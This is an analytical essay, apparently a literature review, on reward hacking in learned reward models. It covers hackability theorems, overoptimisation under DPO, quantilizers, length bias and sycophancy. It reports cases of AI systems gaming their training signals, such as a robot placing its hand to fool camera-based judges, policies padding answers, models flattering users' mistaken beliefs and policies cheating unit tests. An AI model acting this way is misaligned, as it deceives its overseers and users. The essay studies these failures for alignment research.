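However, Theorem 2 offers little practical help. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, it holds essentially because slightly changing the true reward gives another reward that is almost the same on the finite set. The theorem establishes that a safe proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that a reward model fitted to human comparisons will be one. A simplification also does not always exist. One exists if no two policies in the set have equal true reward, apart from the cases excluded by the correction. But if the true reward has many ties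 among varied policies, preserving all of them can make it impossible to simplify anything else.

### Proxies that leave something out

Theorem 1 allows the loss of true reward to be tiny, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which the loss has no limit. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep increasing all of them. It raises the proxy as far as it can, taking resources from the omitted attributes because they do not affect the proxy. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

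Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any level we choose. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) Diminishing returns can produce this condition, since each attribute then adds less utility per unit of resources as it grows. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm and any choice of which attributes to include.

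They give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. For illustration, suppose the first two start at 3 and the last two at about 6.4, so that utility is about 18.8. If the proxy counts only the first two, shifting resources towards them at first raises utility, which peaks at 20 when all four equal 5. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the system keeps shifting resources. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops when the first two reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1. An early test would have been reassuring because it would have shown utility rising.

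It is unclear how closely this model fits learned rewards. It assumes that the robot optimises the proxy to its limit and that the proxy ignores some attributes completely. A reward model can respond to anything labellers notice, so the closest match to an ignored attribute is something no labeller can see, such as a well-hidden factual error. Skalse and colleagues also point out that this model's result depends on diminishing returns and rising costs, whereas their own does not.

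Even if a proxy omits nothing, a slight error in weighting can lead to large losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either stay at an intermediate stage, which matters only as a means to a final goal, or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate stage, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there permanently. The example was built to show the problem, so it is evidence that such losses are possible, but not that they are common.

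Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove more hopeful results. If the robot leaves all omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy matches true utility exactly. If the person can update the proxy at regular intervals to include whichever attributes matter most at that moment, utility improves as long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between updates. Without the assumption about waste, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off at once. These results support frequent human feedback during training, which Leike and colleagues also proposed, at least as much as they support a single check at the end.

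### From the theorem to the recommendation

Skalse and colleagues move from their theorems to their advice in a few sentences and leave some steps implicit. The argument seems to be:

1. A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will almost certainly not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.
2. The policies that training could produce include an open set, so by Theorem 1 the learned reward and the true reward are hackable.
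3. Nobody can predict which policies an optimiser will find, so developers cannot rule out one that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.
4. Developers therefore cannot safely optimise a learned reward as if it specified what they want.
5. Learned rewards can still produce good policies, so developers should use them for that purpose in a safe and controlled setting, and validate each policy before deployment.

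A related argument concerns narrow tasks. If a developer rewards a robot only for cleaning, that reward is a proxy for everything people value, and by Theorem 1 the two are hackable. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and they suspect that encoding those values may be intractable. They therefore also mention alternatives to optimising rewards, including imitation learning. They acknowledge that, with some care, developers have so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

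### Keeping the policy without trusting the reward

The recommendation depends on the fact that a policy is fixed once training stops, so people can observe what it does, whereas developers who trust the reward as a specification go on using it. They perhaps train a successor with it, adapt the policy to a new environment or choose among answers in a released product. Each use is a new search for high scores, and tests of the first policy provide little evidence about the results.

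McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a good policy can come from a reward that is unreliable in this way. They trained each reward model alongside a first policy, using simulated preferences computed from a known true reward. They then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new policies should have done about as well as the first.

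The HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed. Reward learning was run ten times for each setting, and five new policies were trained on each resulting reward. With more training, the first policy did better but the new policies did worse. This is probably because a skilled policy produces mostly good behaviour for people to compare, so the reward model learns little about the bad and mediocre behaviour that a new policy produces early in training.

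A second experiment used a small world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. The network had been trained on few examples from the outer room and sometimes wrongly gave it very high scores. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging made almost no difference to the first policy's performance, so testing that policy alone would not have revealed which reward was better.

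*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar result when the environment changes. In one simple grid world, the learned reward differed significantly from the true one but still produced a good policy. In a modified version of that world, the same reward would lead an agent to an object that destroys the goal, and the agent would earn a true reward of zero.

These results come from simple environments, and McKinney and colleagues caution that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes. Still, they support Skalse and colleagues' important point that good behaviour by the policy trained with a reward model is weak evidence that the reward model is safe to use again. As McKinney and colleagues note, a developer who needs only a policy that works passably in the training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. Doing so gives up some of the benefits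 that Leike and colleagues hoped for, such as training a better algorithm on the same reward.

### Problems with the argument

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a hackable proxy is unsafe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they caution against drawing strong conclusions. In the example with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the policy with the highest proxy reward always takes the third action, which is also the best under the true reward, so fully optimising this hackable proxy does no harm. An optimiser could lose true reward along the way only by moving from the second action to a mixture of the first and third, which ordinary training is unlikely to do.

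The definition of hackability also ignores how much true reward is lost. If the proxy reward for the third action were 2.01 instead of 3, the pair would still be hackable, but switching from the second action to a mixture with more proxy reward would reduce true reward by less than 0.005. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. All nine were presumably hackable in the formal sense, so the researchers could not have used the definition to predict which five would be a problem.

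The definition is also symmetric. A behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward makes a pair hackable, even if no policy would find it in training. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely. They worry more about simple behaviours of this kind, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. They suggest weighting conflicts by how likely training is to encounter them, or ignoring those below some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the second idea for learned models of environments, and proves that conflicts stay below a chosen size if the model is accurate enough and the agent does not plan too far ahead.

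Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the definition as "clearly too restrictive". They require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. Their definition has the advantage of excluding absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and of comparing the optimised policy with one that developers already have.

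The two definitions can classify the same proxy differently. Suppose the base policy takes each of the three actions equally often. The proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3 have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true rewards, and optimising them leads to the best action, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as reward hacking. They also use their definition to prove that a suitable penalty for drifting from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues seems closer to what developers need to know. Skalse and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that would hold whatever happened in training, but almost no proxy can meet it.

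They also accept that limiting optimisation may be enough. They conclude that developers who optimise rewards must prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or controlling optimisation. This is compatible with the view of many supporters of learned rewards, who also want to stop optimising before the score becomes misleading.

### Whether the recommendation follows

Training a policy in a controlled setting still optimises the same hackable reward, so Theorem 1 applies there too. Even if we accept that learned rewards are unsafe to optimise, the theorem alone cannot explain why optimising them is acceptable in the laboratory but not elsewhere. The recommendation needs two further claims that the theorems do not address: that a bad policy can do little damage during training, and that developers can recognise one before they release it.

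There is a theoretical reason to hope that validation can succeed where the reward fails. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* notes that ordinary functions can be unhackable without being equivalent. For example, if one curve rises everywhere and another is flat below zero and rises above it, they never rank two inputs in opposite orders. Rewards cannot be related in this way over an open set of policies, because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. A release test doesn't have to be linear. A test that passed every policy above some level of true reward and failed every policy below it would never put a worse policy ahead of a better one. Validation therefore needs to be accurate only around the pass mark, which is far less than Theorem 1 requires of a reward.

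That hope depends on how developers use the test. If they judge policies with the same reward model that trained them, the test will have the same errors as the reward model. If they retrain until some policy passes, they are also optimising against the test, which becomes another proxy.

The recommendation therefore seems a reasonable precaution, but it does not follow from the theorems. Whether it is better than optimising learned rewards with care, or avoiding them, depends on several empirical questions:

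- How often do policies exploit learned rewards in practice, and how much true reward do people lose when they do?
- How far can developers optimise a learned reward before quality falls, and can they tell when to stop?
- Does making a reward model more accurate reliably reduce the loss?
- Can a policy cause harm while it is still in training?
- Do tests before release detect the bad behaviour that a learned reward has taught?
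- What happens when developers continue to optimise a learned reward after release?

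## The case for avoiding learned rewards

Errors in a reward model do the most harm when developers train a policy to score highly on it. If the model overrates an answer that the policy almost never gives, the error has little effect until training makes that answer common. Almost every learned reward is hackable, and nobody can predict which errors training will exploit, so the most cautious view is that developers should not optimise against learned rewards at all. They could instead fit the policy directly to human choices, reward only what a program can check, or keep the policy close to what people already do.

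### Fitting the policy directly to human choices

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to replace the score r(x, y) with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The leftover term depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two answers, so the usual loss for a reward model becomes

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

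The loss depends only on the probabilities that the two policies give to recorded answers, so training doesn't require generating new answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions, because every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be expressed by some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

Avoiding a learned reward appeals to cautious developers because the policy learns only from answers that people have compared, so it is never trained to find answers that a separate reward model overrates.

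The DPO loss controls only how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Both probabilities can fall, which makes answers that nobody compared more likely. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference policy gives the first and second answers half the time each and never gives the third, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unjudged third answer 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, because the loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not produce this policy, because the reference policy never gives the third answer. Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO can reach through a fitted reward model minimises the DPO loss,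 but that PPO cannot reach every policy that does.

This result concerns which policies minimise the loss, and real training might still avoid the bad ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β, which controls how far the model can drift from the reference policy. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

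All three methods overoptimised. As the models drifted further, their win rates rose and then fell, much as they do when a policy trains against a separate reward model. Most of the runs that allowed more drift did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the problem. A developer could not have found the best model by checking how well each model's implicit reward predicted human choices, because among models of the same size this accuracy had no visible relationship with the win rate.

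The form of the loss helps explain why this happens. With β = 0.1, a policy that implies a 73% preference for one answer must have raised the odds of that answer over the other about 22,000-fold. Most comparisons have a single label, which the loss treats as evidence for a 100% preference, so the loss keeps falling as the policy raises those odds further. IPO instead aims for an increase of fixed size, which probably accounts for some of its better results.

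In a toy problem with one recorded comparison, Rafailov and colleagues also saw the failure that Xu and colleagues had described: the probability of both compared sequences fell during training, and a substantial share moved to sequences outside the data. The language-model experiments used only fairly small models and relied on GPT-4 to judge quality, but the pattern appeared again with another model family and another dataset. Training without a separate reward model clearly does not eliminate overoptimisation.

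### What a separate reward model adds

DPO might still be the better choice if it performed as well as the longer procedure. Xu and colleagues compared it with PPO on several tasks. On a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. They also tested safety, with models of 7 billion parameters, and competitive programming, with models of 34 billion:

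| Training method | Safe answers | Helpfulness score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

The helpfulness score is relative to a model that the safety dataset's creators had released. DPO made the model much safer but slightly less helpful. When Xu and colleagues first applied DPO to a model that had not learned from this dataset, only 55.4% of its answers were safe. They raised this to 95.8% by first training the model to imitate safe answers and then removing comparisons between two safe or two unsafe answers. In programming, the DPO model wrote a lot of meaningless code.

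However, these results are weaker evidence for learned rewards than they seem. In the programming tasks, PPO trained on the results of unit tests, so its success there supports verifiable rewards. In the safety task, iterative DPO had the policy write new answers between rounds of training and used a learned reward model to label them, so it did not avoid learned rewards. PPO also needed careful tuning. A basic version solved 18.0% of introductory problems from a second programming benchmark, compared with 38.6% for imitation alone. Three changes to the training procedure raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

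In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods under tighter controls. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and having the policy generate new answers adds no human judgements. They prove that if the policy and the reward model can represent the same functions and training is perfect, training the policy directly on the comparisons produces the same policy as training a reward model first and optimising against it. They therefore wanted to explain why using a reward model usually works better in practice.

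Both routes used the DPO loss, with the same data and settings, again on Reddit summaries. The direct route trained the policy on the human comparisons. The other trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries for each post, and then trained the policy on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This second route scored roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher when GPT-4o judged the results, and the gap stayed about the same with less of the data. It even improved a policy that had already been through DPO, with no new human feedback.

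Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out explanations. The two routes took the same number of training steps. Adding prompts labelled by the reward model nearly tripled the number of training examples but made almost no difference, so the advantage probably doesn't come from the number of new answers. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks can learn simple functions from less data. The reward model learns the simple function first, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO has to learn the more complicated function directly from the same comparisons.

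If that is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when ROUGE-L replaced the preferences. ROUGE-L roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To judge a summary by that score, a network must have learned the human-written summary, which it could then simply output.

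These are good tests because their results could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. But they cover only one kind of task and small models, and nobody directly measured the complexity of the learned functions. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should be larger for tasks that need longer planning, which Swamy and colleagues left for others to check. If so, avoiding reward models would hurt performance most in long agentic tasks, where undetected reward hacking could also do more damage.

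This explanation also gives a cautious developer reason to worry. A simple reward model helps when its criterion is the right one, but if the criterion is only a rough substitute, such as length, an optimiser that follows it beyond the recorded answers will get worse results.

### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards don't rely on predicted preferences. For the programming tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the policy a reward of 10 if its code passed every test and 0 otherwise, so no labeller's fatigue or bias affects the reward. Distribution shift also matters less, because a test applies the same rule however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

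Tests can still miss flaws. A program that fails on 1% of possible inputs will pass tests on 20 randomly chosen inputs 82% of the time (0.99^20), and then earn the same reward as a correct program. The reward also doesn't measure whether the code is secure, readable or fast unless a test covers those qualities. So a verifiable reward is nearly always hackable in the formal sense as well. Policies that learn to cheat on tests can also learn to misbehave in other ways.

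The developer can at least read a unit test and see what it omits. Omissions are also much easier to fix in a unit test than in a reward model. Adding a test takes a few lines of code, while training a reward model to make a new distinction requires more human comparisons and may change how it scores other outputs.

A harder limitation is that many tasks have no exact check. More than half of the InstructGPT customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have none. A developer can invent a score for such tasks, but it will tend to have the same problem as ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. If the human-written summary is "the dog did not bite the man", then "the dog did bite the man" matches six of its seven words, although it says the opposite, and "nobody was bitten" matches none. ROUGE-L can be computed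 exactly, but it is a much worse guide to whether a summary is faithful than a person's choice between two summaries would be.

Checks can also give the policy too little to learn from. Xu and colleagues found that for many programming problems their starting model wrote no correct program in five attempts. If every attempt fails, they all earn 0, and the rewards don't show which was closest. A reward model could rank the failures, which is one reason developers might combine both kinds of reward, even on tasks with good tests.

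### Imitation and quantilizers

A policy trained only to imitate people has no score to exploit. Most of its mistakes are ones people make, and the rest come from copying them badly. Its main drawback is that training does not push it to outperform them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitation and optimisation called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

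Suppose q = 0.1. The quantilizer never takes an action from the bottom 90%, so each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action that the proxy overlooks, which may be large but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

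average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under D) / q

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, however bad the proxy is. Suppose the trusted distribution is human behaviour. If people cause an average of $50 of hidden damage per decision, the quantilizer causes an average of at most $500. If people take some catastrophic action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000. An unrestricted optimiser would take that action every time if the proxy ranked it first.

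According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores better on the proxy than a quantilizer. If a developer may make each action at most ten times as likely as it was, the best plan is to make the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10 has the same cap, but its chosen answer ranks at about the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer. A quantilizer can also use a learned reward model as its proxy, so it is more a strict limit on how hard anyone optimises learned rewards than a way to avoid them.

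The drawback of a quantilizer is that it gives up rare, excellent actions. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that could find moves like AlphaGo's move 37. If human players would choose such a move once in 10,000 games, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 1,000. Lowering q allows more of these moves but loosens the bound on expected harm in the same proportion.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer is preferable to imitation. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates actions in the trusted distribution by at most k on average. Imitation then guarantees a true reward of at least the average proxy reward minus k, while a quantilizer guarantees at least its own, higher, average proxy reward minus k/q. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if it raises the average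 proxy reward by more than 9k when q = 0.1, or by more than k when q = 0.5. If the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitation is the safest choice. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that quantilizers are best if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies, such as rewarding a one-legged robot for leaning forward when its real task was to hop. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a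 guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's had to learn from samples. The pinball result may be partly due to a lack of data, since only 380 games were recorded and a quantilizer that copied the best quarter had just 95 to learn from.

The bound also depends on the source of the trusted distribution. If a language model trained on internet text writes a scam once in 1,000 answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could write one once in 100. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With the same q, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately can make a particular sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely, and over a long task the bound soon becomes useless. Choosing among whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

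### What remains in dispute

The alternatives to learned rewards have serious drawbacks. DPO also overoptimises, and the best controlled comparison suggests that it makes worse use of the same human judgements than training on a learned reward does. Exact checks cover only some of what people want, and the methods with the firmest guarantees give up much of the improvement that makes training on rewards attractive.

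The opponent can still dispute whether these comparisons measure the right thing. GPT-4, GPT-4o or another trained model judged nearly all the open-ended answers, and if such judges share the reward model's errors, a policy that exploits those errors will look better than it is. Average win rates are also a poor measure of rare, severe failures, which are the main reason for caution. A method that wins 42% of comparisons and loses 30% might still be more likely to produce a model that does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses.

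The right choice also depends on the task. A gain of ten percentage points in preference seems well worth having in a tool that summarises Reddit posts, where a bad answer does little harm. But it would be a poor reason to give up a bound on expected damage in an agent that can move a company's money, provided someone can find a distribution of actions safe enough to start from.

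## Whether learned rewards are exploited in practice

Almost every learned reward is hackable in the formal sense, but a policy in training may never find the behaviour that would exploit it. In the documented cases policies did find it, and the reward errors had different sources. Some reward models were trained on judgements from people who could not see what had happened. Others relied on a feature that often accompanies good answers, such as length. Others accurately learned a labeller preference that developers did not want.

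### The hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its attempts from video, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' choices accurately. The evaluators made the mistake, because a flat image gives little sense of depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge distances.

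The post doesn't report how often the robot did this, and the behaviour harmed nobody. It was also easy to fix, since the gap would have been visible from a second angle. The same problem is harder for people who judge language models when they can see an answer but not the facts behind it. Later experiments found that models can learn to persuade such evaluators that wrong answers are right.

### Longer answers

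The best-measured early case of reward exploitation in language models is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human comparisons of answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical questions with upvotes in place of comparisons; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

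To separate reward gains due to length from other gains, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
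|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. On all three datasets, optimising a formula that ignores an answer's content did about as well as optimising a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, measured by win rate against the model before PPO.

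Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful to readers.

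The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, although the human choices favoured longer answers only slightly. The model predicted 61.5% of those choices. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data for length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. The original model seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer answers.

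### What newer reward models do about length

Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older. Each chose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The older model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

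Hedging also lowered scores. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Given two wrong answers, all five models tended to score the confident one higher. InstructGPT, by contrast, tended to hedge. The order of the answer options also affected scores, as did resemblance to particular language models' writing styles, though usually only weakly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs, and proposes a correction that developers can apply when the model scores an answer.

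These are errors in scoring, and Fein and colleagues did not examine how far policies learn to exploit them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the same reward models. Each run subtracted a different penalty per token from the reward. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

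This is probably because hedging takes words and reward models already score confident answers highly, so a length penalty pushes the policy towards unjustified confidence. In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training. On these measures, optimising a current reward model did detectable harm only when a length penalty was added to repair it. The result comes from one small model trained for 600 steps and may not hold for longer training.

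A correction can also appear to work when it has not. Lamparth and colleagues tested an earlier method, which reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. The correlation among answers to the same prompt matters more because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend on how those answers compare.

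The benchmarks used to evaluate reward models may share their biases. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automated search for superficial clues to the correct label in RewardBench 2, the benchmark behind the leaderboard. In the factuality section, headings helped predict which answer was labelled better, as did a teacherly opening in the mathematics section. An apologetic refusal was by far the strongest clue in the safety section, but this may not be an error, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. Still, a reward model could apparently get part of its score on this benchmark from formatting.

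### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike length bias, it may be something labellers really prefer, in which case the reward model has predicted their preferences correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. That seems right if people want correct answers from an assistant, even when they choose flattering ones in a quick comparison.

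Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

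They then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and had the model score three answers to each: a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user, a plain correction, and a correction with an explanation. The model scored the sycophantic answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

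The 95% figure probably exaggerates the bias. The plain corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 according to a similar preference model, so polish and detail could explain much of the difference. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison but covers only the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers given the same choice between sycophantic and explained answers also tended to prefer the truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from ignorance than from a wish to be agreed with.

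More recent evidence suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta project, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Many of the larger gaps occurred where the user was right.

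There were important exceptions, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap seems to have depended heavily on who gave the feedback and what instructions they received. This supports the view that developers can make learned rewards safer by collecting better data.

### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

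A small bias in the comparisons can have a large effect after training. Suppose a reward model has learned that people choose an agreeable answer over an otherwise equal correction 56% of the time. The gap between the two scores is 0.24. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.24 / 0.1), or about 11. A policy that agreed with the user's mistake 5% of the time before training would do so 37% of the time afterwards.

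Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Under the exact solution, a behaviour becomes more common if and only if it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's answers. Sycophancy may therefore increase even if most people prefer corrections, because at low β a few agreeable answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. But if the reference policy almost never endorses the user's mistake, such endorsements remain rare under weak optimisation.

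To see how often reward models create this pressure, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common as n increased, and on the rest it made it less common. So a single reward model can make a policy more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority, which an overall average would not show.

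Fein and colleagues measured the same bias more strictly. They kept only the questions that each reward model got right when the user suggested no answer, then added a suggestion and recorded how often the model scored the suggested answer highest. An ideal model would do so for 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
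|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The newer models do better overall, but two of similar size, both near the top of the leaderboard, differ by 34 points on wrong suggestions. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by deleting the direction in the network's internal activations that best tracked it. This reduced the length, hedging and answer-order biases. It could not reduce errors from the agreement bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

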